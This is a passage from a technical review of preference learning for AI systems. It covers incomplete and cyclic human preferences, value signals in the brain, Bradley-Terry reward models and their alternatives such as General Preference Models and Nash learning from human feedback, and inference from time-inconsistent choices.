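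S and E cannot be equally good, because anything better than E would then also be better than S, and E+ is better than E but not better than S. A utility function would represent having no preference between S and E as u(S) = u(E). Since u(E+) > u(E), it would follow that u(E+) > u(S), and the person would prefer to emigrate with the $500.

One objection is that the person has a ranking but can't work out what it is. They would notice the $500 if nothing else differed, but could easily overlook it in a decision about freedom and poverty. If their preferences are complete but noisy in this way, larger sums should gradually make them more likely to emigrate. Ordinary choice data can't easily settle whether a ranking exists, because people who have to choose will pick something even if they have no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two experimental papers, from 2019 and 2023, as evidence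 that some people's preferences are incomplete.

Giving each option a range of numbers helps only if the rule for comparing ranges is right. Suppose one option beats another exactly when its whole range lies above the other's. If E+ beats E, its range must start above the end of E's. If S neither beats nor loses to either of them, its range must span the gap between theirs. Now improve staying by $500 as well, and call the result S+. If S+ beats S, its whole range must lie above S's, and therefore above E's. The person would then have to prefer S+ to E, even though the extra $500 may not settle that choice either.

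Separate scores for each value avoid the problem. If the scores stand for freedom and security, we might have:

| Option | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| S | 9 | 2 |
| S+ | 9 | 2.1 |
| E | 1 | 8 |
| E+ | 1 | 8.1 |

Suppose one option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on one. Then S+ beats S and E+ beats E, but neither way of staying can be ranked against either way of emigrating. An AI system that has to choose between staying and emigrating for the person can't do so from these scores alone.

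Preferences that depend on the past are also hard to encode in a reward function. Visiting a friend on Friday may matter more if one promised on Monday to go, but the reward for the visit can reflect this only if the description of Friday's state includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories could represent this difference. But as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, without further restrictions it could also "explain" any behaviour by assigning a score of 1 only to what the person did.

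### Value signals in the brain

Economists have traditionally claimed only that people behave as if they maximise utility, not that they calculate it. In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. They inferred the relative value of the juices from the monkeys' choices. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one offer, and others in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose, regardless of which juice it was.

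A neuron's firing rate isn't a utility score, however, because it adapts to the range of values on offer. The same rate might stand for a small amount of juice in a session with small rewards and a much larger amount in another. The other options can also matter. Neuroscientists often model their effect with divisive normalisation:

Rᵢ = K Vᵢ / (σ + ΣVⱼ).

Here Rᵢ is the firing rate for option i, Vᵢ is its value, and the sum runs over all the options on offer. K sets the maximum rate, and σ keeps the rate low when all the values are small. With K = 100 and σ = 10:

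| Option | Value | Firing rate with A and B on offer | Firing rate with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 32 |
| C | 25 | not on offer | 20 |

Adding C reduces the difference between A and B from 10 to 8. If the random variation in firing stays the same, the chooser should pick B over A by mistake more often. But the formula divides every value by the same amount, so it never changes which option has the highest firing rate. On its own, it can't explain a decoy that makes people favour a different hotel. The formula is also compatible with fixed preferences, because V stays the same and only the firing rates change.

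Kenway Louie, Mel Khaw and Paul Glimcher reported in 2013 that monkeys and people got worse at choosing between the best two options as the value of a third option rose. In 2020, Sebastian Gluth and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in people, and concluded that valuable options instead affect choices by attracting attention. The formula may describe some neurons well and still predict human choices poorly.

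Researchers also disagree about the value signals. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues found that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex could bias monkeys' choices, which suggests that activity there helps cause choices. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not calculate economic values at all, because an animal can learn what to do without giving each option a value.

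### The argument that values are hard to specify

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used earlier neuroscience to argue that nobody can easily write down human values for an AI system to follow. They start from choice blindness and similar findings, which suggest that people cannot simply look inward and report what they want. Perhaps neuroscientists could read a simple set of values from the brain instead. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that this is unlikely for several reasons:

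- At least two processes assign value. A habit-based process favours actions that have worked before, while a goal-directed one considers what an action will lead to.
- The brain keeps adjusting the results of both as it learns.
- It may calculate the value of a thing by combining separate values for many of its properties.
- The result usually depends on a reference point, such as what the person is looking at or already owns.

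They conclude that human values, as the brain encodes them, are "dynamic, complex, and difficult to specify".

The brain's complexity is weak evidence that preferences are complex, because complicated machinery can follow a simple rule. Someone who always takes the larger sum of money needs millions of neurons to see the numbers and reach for the cash, yet one line describes their preference. A value signal in the brain also doesn't show that the brain stores a fixed function. A calculator can add two numbers without storing a list of every possible sum, and the brain may likewise work out a value only when it faces a choice.

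But a calculation can still be consistent. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, and a brain that calculated values this way would have a utility function without storing it as a list. The test is whether anything besides the option itself affects the result. People's choices and the prices they put on options are more direct evidence of this than the brain's wiring, and that evidence supports Muehlhauser and Helm's conclusion better than most of the neuroscience they cite.

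In narrow settings, one function can work well. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold et al., 2021) tested four macaques on gambles for fruit juice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition requires that, for any three ranked options, some probabilistic mix of the best and worst is as good as the middle one. For a wide range of gambles, the monkeys chose such a mix as often as the middle option. However, the researchers trained the monkeys for months and began recording only once their preferences seemed stable. The experiment also used only one kind of reward, so it did not test conflicts between different values.

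Muehlhauser and Helm also suggest, more hopefully, that the goal-directed process might contain a consistent "hidden" utility function that habits prevent people from following. If so, researchers could try to extract that function, and perhaps extrapolate from it to what people would want on reflection. A later section examines this proposal.

Some of the evidence for two competing processes now looks weaker. It came partly from a task in which people make two choices in a row and learn from the rewards. Their behaviour seemed to mix habit with planning, but Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare found in 2020 that people relied almost entirely on planning when they got clearer instructions. The apparent mixture may have come from people misunderstanding the task, although habits do exist outside it.

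Removing habits might not produce one consistent function. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people gave conflicting answers when they priced unfamiliar gambles and when they chose between two gambles, even though both tasks are deliberate.

### Defining values by the feelings attached to concepts

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that preferences are the wrong basis for defining human values, because a list of choices leaves out the reasons behind them. For example, American law once gave landowners control of all the air above their land. When aeroplanes arrived, a record of people's support for that rule would not have shown whether they minded planes overhead. Someone who knew why landowners wanted control could have guessed that most would lose little by letting planes through.

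Sotala starts instead from reinforcement learning, in which a value function estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation. People group situations into concepts and attach good or bad feelings to many of them. Someone who was attacked on a street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts of this kind, and that the feelings attached to them encode at least part of the brain's value function.

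This definition could help explain how people apply old values to new situations, but most of the evidence for it is indirect. For example, teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how often they engaged in those behaviours, but this doesn't show that feelings store the value function. People can also want something without liking it, as in some compulsions. Sotala gives priority to liking, on the intuition that it is closer to what really matters to people, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

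Preferences change with the state of the body. Rats usually dislike and avoid very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. An observer who watched them only when they had enough salt would record a steady dislike of it.

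## What reward models do with cyclic comparisons

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent a preference cycle. Training on cyclic comparisons still produces best-fitting scores, but those scores can predict the opposite of what people chose in some comparisons.

### The best fit to a cycle

Suppose people compare three responses, equally often for each pair:

| Pair | How often people choose the first | Best Bradley-Terry prediction |
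|---|---|---|
| A against B | 90% | 60% |
| B against C | 90% | 60% |
| A against C | 40% | 70% |

With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores are the ones that predict the right total number of wins for each response. A's win rates add up to 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, B's to 1.0 and C's to 0.7. B wins exactly half its comparisons, so its score falls midway between the other two. If A leads B by d, it leads C by 2d, and d must satisfy

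1/(1 + exp(−d)) + 1/(1 + exp(−2d)) = 1.3.

The solution is d ≈ 0.42, which gives the predictions in the last column. The model underestimates how often people prefer A to B and B to C, and it predicts that they usually prefer A to C, when they usually choose C. A language model trained on these scores will therefore learn to produce A. There is some justification for this, since A beats a randomly chosen rival 65% of the time and C only 35%.

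Only the totals affect the fit. People whose choices matched the last column exactly would be transitive and would produce the same three scores. So a cycle doesn't show in the scores, and a developer has to check the predictions against the data pair by pair to find one. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) note in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the resulting ranking matches the Borda count, a voting method that ranks candidates by how well they do on average against all the others.

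The scores also depend on which pairs the developers collect. If they collect more comparisons of A with C, d shrinks. When they have four times as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair, all three responses get the same score. With even more, C ranks first and A last, although nobody's preferences have changed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that reward models generally depend on their training data in this way. A model that takes both responses as input together can learn each pair's win rate separately.

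### When scores can fit exactly

If people choose A over B with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p). Write L(A,B) for the logarithm of these odds. The Bradley-Terry model sets L(A,B) equal to r(A) − r(B), so going round any three responses gives

L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0.

Dong and colleagues call the left side the cycle sum. If it isn't zero, no scores can fit all three win rates.

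If the cycle sum is zero for every three responses, exact scores exist. We can construct them by choosing any response Z, giving it a score of 0, and giving every other response y the score r(y) = L(y,Z). For any A and B, L(A,B) + L(B,Z) + L(Z,A) = 0, so L(A,B) = L(A,Z) − L(B,Z) = r(A) − r(B).

In the example above, the cycle sum is ln 9 + ln 9 + ln 1.5, or about 4.8. In the example that introduced the Bradley-Terry model, the sum was ln 3 + ln 2 − ln 6 = 0, so one set of scores fitted every row.

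This condition is stricter than transitivity. If people chose A over B, B over C and A over C, each 90% of the time, their choices would be transitive, but the cycle sum would be ln 9. An exact fit would need odds of 81 to 1 for A over C, or about 99%. A poor fit therefore doesn't prove that preferences are cyclic.

### Cycles among consistent raters

In the 1780s, the mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. The adviser's three daily rankings would produce such a cycle if they came from three different raters, with the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B.

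Each of these raters has a utility function, so a system could learn three separate reward functions and would then have to decide how to weigh the raters against each other. This approach doesn't work for a single person whose preferences form a cycle, because that person has no utility function to learn.

Pooled data can sometimes show that some individuals have cyclic preferences. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so if everyone were consistent, the three percentages would total at most 200% (a form of the triangle inequality). In the opening example, they total 90% + 90% + 60% = 240%. If the same mix of people judged every pair and nobody answered carelessly, at least 40% of them must hold all three cyclic preferences.

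When the three percentages add up to 200% or less, pooled data cannot show whether individual people have cyclic preferences. Suppose people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. They could be an equal mix of people with the consistent rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or they could all have the same cyclic preferences and give the wrong answer a third of the time. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking each person about all three pairs. Nobody would answer in a cycle in the first case, while a third of people would in the second. Asking every question twice, as Birnbaum did, would help separate errors from real cycles.

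A majority cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that raters rank the responses at random, which gives any three responses at least a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. Dividing n responses into separate groups of three shows that the chance of no cycle is at most (17/18)ⁿᐟ³. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44% with 30 responses and about 90% with 120.

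People's rankings agree with each other far more than random rankings do. Only 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests drawn from real ranked ballots had a cycle. When a cycle does occur among poor responses, it does little harm if some other response beats them all.

### How cyclic real feedback is

The best public evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) analysed 33,000 conversations from the site, involving 20 models. Voting methods based on head-to-head results gave mostly the same rankings as the site's Elo ratings, which are closely related to Bradley-Terry scores. The analysis did find some cycles, including one among three low-ranked models.

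*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat each of the other models it selected from this dataset more than half the time, but the win rates violated stronger forms of transitivity. The data therefore had a clear winner, even though no single scale could explain all the results. These win rates average over many prompts, so cycles on individual prompts could cancel out.

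Other datasets show that people's feedback is inconsistent without showing that it is cyclic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 cases (20%) in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. Conflicting scores can come from carelessness or a change of mind, so the 20% figure is not an estimate of how often people have cyclic preferences.

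Some developers treat cycles as a data-quality problem. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), they typically appear when:

- two answers differ in style but say much the same thing
- the task is subjective and has several defensible answers
- groups of raters disagree.

One method uses a trusted reward model to find comparisons that create cycles, then corrects them or gives them less weight. This makes sense when the options are nearly tied, but when the cycles come from groups with conflicting preferences, it may erase a real disagreement.

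*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and training, and concludes that most observed cycles are noise. That is plausible, but removing cycles also removes comparisons between closely matched responses, and these may be the least useful comparisons even when the judgements are sincere.

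Language models that judge responses also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested AI judges on long answers to questions and found cycles in 4.7% of the testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that a model's inconsistent choices, like a person's, could come from errors or from changing rankings.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain language models' choices, and rejected this for every combination of model and dataset. In a dilemma about whom to sacrifice, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The training data for reward models that learn from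 AI judgements will therefore contain some systematic cycles, whether or not human judgements do.

### Whether better features help

A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, then calculates a score from the list. Two responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong and colleagues argue that this creates a trade-off, because a richer embedding distinguishes more responses, but this also exposes more cycles that no score can fit.

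A reward model's avoidable error can be divided into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the model confuses responses that people treat differently. The agreement cost arises because no set of scores can match the win rates the model can still distinguish.

In one example, people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. An embedding with only one number gives A and C the same value. Since A usually beats B and C usually loses to B, the two results average to a tie, which hides the cycle. All the error is then embedding loss. Adding a second number distinguishes the three responses, but the cycle sum is now 3 ln 2, and all the error becomes agreement cost.

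The total error is the same in both cases, because the model does best by giving all three responses equal scores. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, richer features cannot raise the lowest achievable total, since the model can ignore them. But in tests that included joke ratings and sushi rankings, Dong and colleagues found that the total was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size. This probably reflects how they built the embeddings or fitted the scores, so it's weak evidence that developers should prefer simpler features. Richer features alone still cannot remove the error that comes from cycles.

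### Separating the ranking from the cycle

One alternative is to divide the log-odds into a part that scores can fit and a part that they cannot. For three responses, the cyclic part is a third of the cycle sum for each pair, and the rest is transitive. In the opening example:

| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
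| C over A | 0.41 | −1.19 | 1.60 |

The transitive part comes from scores of 0.60 for A, 0 for B and −0.60 for C. With more responses, we can score each one by its average log-odds against the whole set, counting 0 for the comparison with itself. The differences between these scores form the transitive part, and the rest of the log-odds form the cyclic part.

*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) uses a general version of this result, called the Hodge decomposition. The split is unique, and its two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the square of the whole. In the example, the cyclic part accounts for 78% of the total.

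This percentage measures how badly scores fit, but it overstates how cyclic people's preferences are. The transitive choices with three win rates of 90% also have a cyclic part, because their cycle sum isn't zero. Almost all sets of win rates estimated from a limited number of comparisons have one too.

### Giving each response a position

A network that reads two responses together can learn cyclic preferences. But comparing every pair among K responses takes about K² runs of the network, and its answer may change if the responses are given in the opposite order. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the General Preference Model, which avoids both problems by processing each response once and representing it as a vector instead of a single score.

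In the simplest version, the position has two coordinates. If A is at (a₁, a₂) and B is at (b₁, b₂), the log-odds that people choose A over B are

s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so s is skew-symmetric, like the function v(x, y) that represented cycles earlier. These positions fit the opening example, which no scores could do:

| Response | Position |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
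| B | (0, 2.20) |
| C | (−1, −0.41) |

For A over B, s = 1 × 2.20 − 0 × 0 = 2.20, which gives 90%. For B over C, s = 0 × (−0.41) − 2.20 × (−1) = 2.20, which again gives 90%. For C over A, s = (−1) × 0 − (−0.41) × 1 = 0.41, which gives 60%.

If every response has 1 as its second coordinate, s becomes a₁ − b₁, and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Larger versions use several pairs of coordinates and add up the results, using weights that depend on the prompt. With enough coordinates, they can represent any pattern of win rates between 0 and 100%.

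Zhang and colleagues tested the model on four datasets that they built to contain cycles, using ratings of responses for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. A model that gives one score to each response can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so 63% is close to the best a Bradley-Terry model could do, although Zhang and colleagues liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing.

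The two-coordinate version can't represent a fourth response that beats all three responses in a cycle, even though such clear winners may be common. In this version, a response beats everything less than half a turn anticlockwise from it around the origin. Three responses in a cycle surround the origin, so no half-turn can include all of them.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding more coordinates helps, but that for any fixed number some cycle will still leave no room for a clear winner. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model solves this by adding an ordinary score:

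s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic part.

A response with a high enough score beats everything in the cycle, regardless of the cyclic part. On artificial data with a cycle and a clear winner, this model found the winner faster and reached higher final accuracy than a General Preference Model with four coordinates.

In practice, the ranking and the cyclic part are not fully separated. Full separation requires the positions in the cyclic part to average (0, 0), but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may include some of the ranking. Its size is therefore not a reliable measure of how cyclic people's preferences are.

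### A policy that no rival beats

A system that can predict cyclic preferences still needs a way to choose a response. No response in a cycle is best, because for each one there is another that people prefer. Munos and colleagues propose a method called Nash learning from human feedback. It looks for a policy, here a set of probabilities for giving each response, that no other policy beats more than half the time. Game theorists call such a policy a Nash equilibrium.

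In rock-paper-scissors, let r, p and s be the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the chance of winning minus the chance of losing is p − s. Against paper it is s − r, and against scissors it is r − p. For a policy to be unbeatable, all three must be at least zero. They add up to zero, so each must be zero, which gives r = p = s = 1/3.

In any cycle of three, the policy gives each response with a probability proportional to how far the win rate between the other two is from 50%. In the opening example, the margins are 40 points for B over C, 10 points for C over A and 40 points for A over B, so the policy gives A with probability 4/9, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 4/9. It has a 50% win rate against any other policy, whereas always giving A would lose 60% of the time to always giving C.

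If one response beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that response. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) describe this property in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* and note that voting theorists call this equilibrium a maximal lottery.

Nash learning and a reward model can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose people choose A over B 51% of the time, A over C 51% and B over C 99%. Nash learning picks A because a majority prefers it to each alternative, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of comparisons ranks B first because it wins more comparisons in total. Most people would probably consider B the better choice, so majority preference over each alternative isn't always the right standard.

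To train a language model this way, Munos and colleagues repeat these steps:

1. The current model writes a response to a prompt.
2. A blend of the current model and the original one writes a rival response.
3. A preference model estimates the probability that people would choose the first response.
4. Training makes the first response more likely if this probability is above one half, and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

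Training against the blended rival helps because a model trained only to beat its latest version can cycle endlessly, from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Munos and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their method converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred the best version's summaries to those of a model trained with an ordinary reward 60% of the time. For a version that competed only against itself, the figure was 49%. They say the comparison is not meant to show that either approach is better, because the results also depend on the quality of the reward model and the preference model.

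### Tasks with many steps

Cycles can also arise when people judge a robot's behaviour over thousands of steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who compares a robot's movements on position, speed and stability and, like May's students, prefers whichever is better on two of the three.

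Colaço Carr and colleagues replace the reward function with a function that compares two state-action pairs, and call the resulting problem a Markov decision contest. They prove that, if the robot's long-run behaviour doesn't depend on where it starts, some unbeatable policy depends only on the current state, though it may involve choosing actions at random. A computer can find this policy in time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, as it can with an ordinary reward function. This is surprising because the obvious method checks every way of assigning an action to each state, and the number of ways grows exponentially with the number of states.

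They also tested a learning algorithm on 13 simulated robot tasks, 11 with ordinary rewards and two with cyclic preferences. In one of the cyclic tasks, a walking robot was judged on three features by the two-out-of-three rule, and the best policy had to divide its time equally among the three. The results show that an algorithm can learn from cyclic preferences in long tasks, but not that people would like the resulting behaviour.

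### Whether cycles explain the gains

Several of these models have beaten ordinary reward models on standard tests. RewardBench asks a model to pick the better of two responses, and RewardBench 2 mostly asks it to find the best of four:

| Model and size | Test | Bradley-Terry | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Preference Model, 2B | RewardBench | 74.9 | 82.3 | +7.4 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | RewardBench | 90.6 | 91.9 | +1.3 |
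| General Preference Model, 2B | RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 56.4 | +0.5 |
| General Preference Model, 8B | RewardBench 2 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 0.0 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, 2B | RewardBench 2 | 55.9 | 57.6 | +1.7 |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, 8B | RewardBench 2 | 70.1 | 71.0 | +0.9 |

(Sizes are in billions of parameters. Each alternative is the best of two or more versions with different numbers of coordinates, which slightly favours it.)

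These gains are poor evidence that human preferences are cyclic. A single pair of responses can't form a cycle, and a model can do well at picking the best of four responses by ranking them well. The alternatives have more outputs to adjust during training, which may help them learn the ranking better. The advantage was also much smaller for the larger models, which suggests that Bradley-Terry's main weakness in these tests wasn't its inability to represent cycles.

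Some of the differences are also very small. Huang and colleagues emphasise their model's lead on questions with several equally good answers, where the 8B version scored 74.5% against 73.5%. Scores on this part of the test move in steps of about 0.98 points, as they would with 102 questions, so the lead is a single question. Removing one of the constraints that their theory relies on raised the average for another 8B version from 70.7% to 71.3%, higher than any result for the full model.

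The results are also mixed when developers use these models to train chatbots. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an AI judge prefers a chatbot's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of training, the chatbots that Zhang and colleagues trained with the General Preference Model had higher win rates than those trained with a Bradley-Terry model in all four comparisons. But they also wrote longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry versions did better in all four.

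Huang and colleagues report that their hybrid model won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, with a training schedule that emphasises the ranking first and the cycles later. The figure for ordinary rewards with a standard schedule was 40.9%.

The largest gain comes from *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, the chatbot writes eight responses, and a General Preference Model with three pairs of coordinates compares them. For each pair of coordinates, the method averages each response's scores against the other seven. It rescales these averages so that no pair of coordinates can dominate, adds them up for each response, and trains the chatbot towards the responses with the highest totals. If one pair starts to account for too much of the variation, the method reduces its weight.

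On AlpacaEval 2.0, this chatbot won 56.5% of comparisons after correction for length, against 41.9% for one trained similarly with a Bradley-Terry reward. It also scored higher on three other tests, including MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69). However, one pair of coordinates is enough to represent cycles, and the version with one pair won only 44.2%. So the ability to represent cycles explains at most about 2 of the 15 points. Most of the gain appeared only with several pairs of coordinates. Rescaling them separately added about 4 points, and adjusting their weights during training added nearly 4.

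This suggests that the method works mainly by stopping the chatbot from exploiting one aspect of quality, such as length, at the expense of the others. Several ordinary scores, rescaled in the same way, might do this too, but Umer and colleagues did not include a baseline that tested this. They also used only one starting chatbot and one source of preference data, so the gain may differ in size in other settings.

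A better test of whether modelling cycles helps would use prompts on which the same people have repeatedly compared three responses. If models that can represent cycles do better for that reason, their advantage should be largest where people's choices reliably form a cycle and disappear where their choices are transitive. The Bradley-Terry model in this test should also have as many adjustable parameters as the model it is compared with.

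### Whether people want a random answer

Even if a system predicts someone's cyclic preferences perfectly, a randomised policy may not give them what they want. In the opening example, Nash learning gives C as often as A, although C loses to B 90% of the time and has the lowest average win rate. This protects against a rival that always answers A. But a person using a chatbot usually sees one response with no rival, so the protection may be worth little to them.

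The case for the equilibrium lottery is stronger if the person's preferences fit Fishburn's theory, in which the value of one lottery over another is an average over their possible outcomes. Such a person likes the equilibrium lottery at least as much as any single response, but only before the draw. If the lottery produces A, they would still rather have C.

When raters are individually consistent but disagree with each other, randomising can give each group its preferred response some of the time. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises the Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same response, and a tiny change in the group sizes can make it switch to another. The Nash policy gives each response about a third of the time, and its probabilities change only slightly when the group sizes do. Munos and colleagues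 argue that this better reflects the diversity of people's preferences.

However, a lottery does not match the responses to the people who want them. If one user ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B, each gets their favourite a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. A system that learned a separate reward function for each user could give everyone their favourite every time. A lottery makes more sense when everyone must share the same outcome, such as a single policy for a whole organisation.

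Ma and colleagues compare AI agents by using the equilibrium to find a set of winners, which includes every agent with a probability above zero. A chatbot could also show its user a shortlist of options chosen this way. If the user has cyclic preferences, their choice may then depend on how the chatbot displays the options, since people choose more transitively when a display helps them judge each option as a whole.

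## Inferring preferences from time-inconsistent behaviour

Someone whose preferences reverse over time may well have a utility function for a learner to find, unlike someone with cyclic preferences. A hyperbolic discounter can assign a fixed reward to every outcome, with only the weights on those rewards changing as the outcomes get closer. But to recover the rewards from the person's actions, a learner needs to know how they weigh delay and whether they anticipate their own reversals.

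### Three people at the gym

In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the rewards, one step apart, are −1 for joining, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit, with 0 for going home. With weights of 1/(1 + t), the full plan is worth 1 at the start, but exercising is worth −1 once the person has joined. What they do depends on how they handle this change:

- A naive person doesn't see it coming. At each step, they make the best plan by their current weights and assume that they will carry it out. They join, then go home.
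- A sophisticated person predicts it. They know that they would go home after joining, so joining only costs them 1, and they go home straight away.
- A resolute person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start. They join and exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting all three types follow the ordinary optimal policy.

A resolute person may act differently in the same situation depending on when they made their plan. Suppose they can have a reward of 2 now or 3 at the next step. If they plan now, the options are worth 2 and 3/2, so they take the 2. If they made their plan two steps ago, the options were worth 2/3 and 3/4, so they wait for the 3. A model of a resolute person therefore has to keep track of time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) reports that artificial agents with general discount functions learned faster and earned more when their policies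 could change with time, but it studies planning with known rewards, not inferring unknown ones.

### What the wrong discount function does

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the field alongside the branch of economics that studies the same problem, and the standard model it gives for both uses a single discount factor.

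Suppose an observer watches the three people at the gym and assumes that they discount exponentially with γ = 0.9 and make no mistakes. The observer knows the rewards for exercising and going home and, for the sophisticated and resolute people, the reward for joining.

| Person | What they do | What the observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Joins, then goes home | Joining is worth at least 0, and the benefit at most 17.8 |
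| Sophisticated | Goes home | The benefit is worth at most 19.0 |
| Resolute | Joins and exercises | The benefit is worth at least 19.0 |

An exponential discounter would join the gym and then go home only if they didn't mind paying the fee, so an AI system that assumed exponential discounting might infer that the naive person doesn't mind either and sign them up for a second gym. Choosing a different discount factor γ doesn't help, because with the true rewards, joining makes sense only if γ is above 0.59, and going home afterwards only if it is below 0.53.

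The observer thinks that the sophisticated person cares much less about fitness than the person really does. If the observer also estimated γ, any value below 0.59 would fit the true rewards, and the person would seem to care little about the future.

The conclusion about the resolute person is correct, but the observer may still predict their behaviour wrongly. If a resolute person is given a free day pass and makes their plan at the gym door, the observer expects them to exercise. They will go home instead, because exercising is worth −1 from there.

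### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that considers several of these explanations at once. It starts from a generative model, a program that takes a person's utilities, beliefs and biases and produces their choices. If the person knows the state of the world, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(α EU(s, a, d)), where

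EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1).

Here U is the utility of an action, k sets how steeply the person discounts, and d is how many steps ahead they are imagining. The next state is s′ and the next action is a′. The parameter α sets how reliably the person picks the best action, as β does in the Boltzmann model.

When the person actually acts, d is 0. The naive and sophisticated types differ only in how they imagine their next action. A naive person imagines choosing with a delay of d + 1, while a sophisticated person imagines choosing with a delay of 0, as they will when the time comes. In the gym example, where k = 1, the naive person at the start imagines being at the gym one step later, with a delay of 1. They value exercising there at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so they expect to do it. When they arrive, the delay is 0 and the value is −1.

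The learner then uses Bayes' rule to infer what produced the choices, as Ramachandran and Amir's method does, but it assigns probabilities to full descriptions of a person, not just to reward functions. Each description covers the person's utilities, initial beliefs, type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all), k and α.

Evans and colleagues gave every value within a fixed range the same prior probability and calculated posterior probabilities for a grid of values. The output is a distribution over complete explanations of the person's behaviour, so it can show, for example, that someone either likes doughnuts or has trouble resisting them.

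### The restaurant example

Evans and colleagues tested the learner on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. Each restaurant gives one utility on arrival and another one step later, so a doughnut can be tempting from nearby even if the café is better overall.

Alice takes the shortest route to the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to the other doughnut shop, which was closer to where she started. The learner infers that Alice either chooses very erratically or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them.

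Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the tempting shop. The learner may conclude that she is sophisticated. But if the noodle shop is closed and Beth might not have known this, she may have been heading there and then settled for the café.

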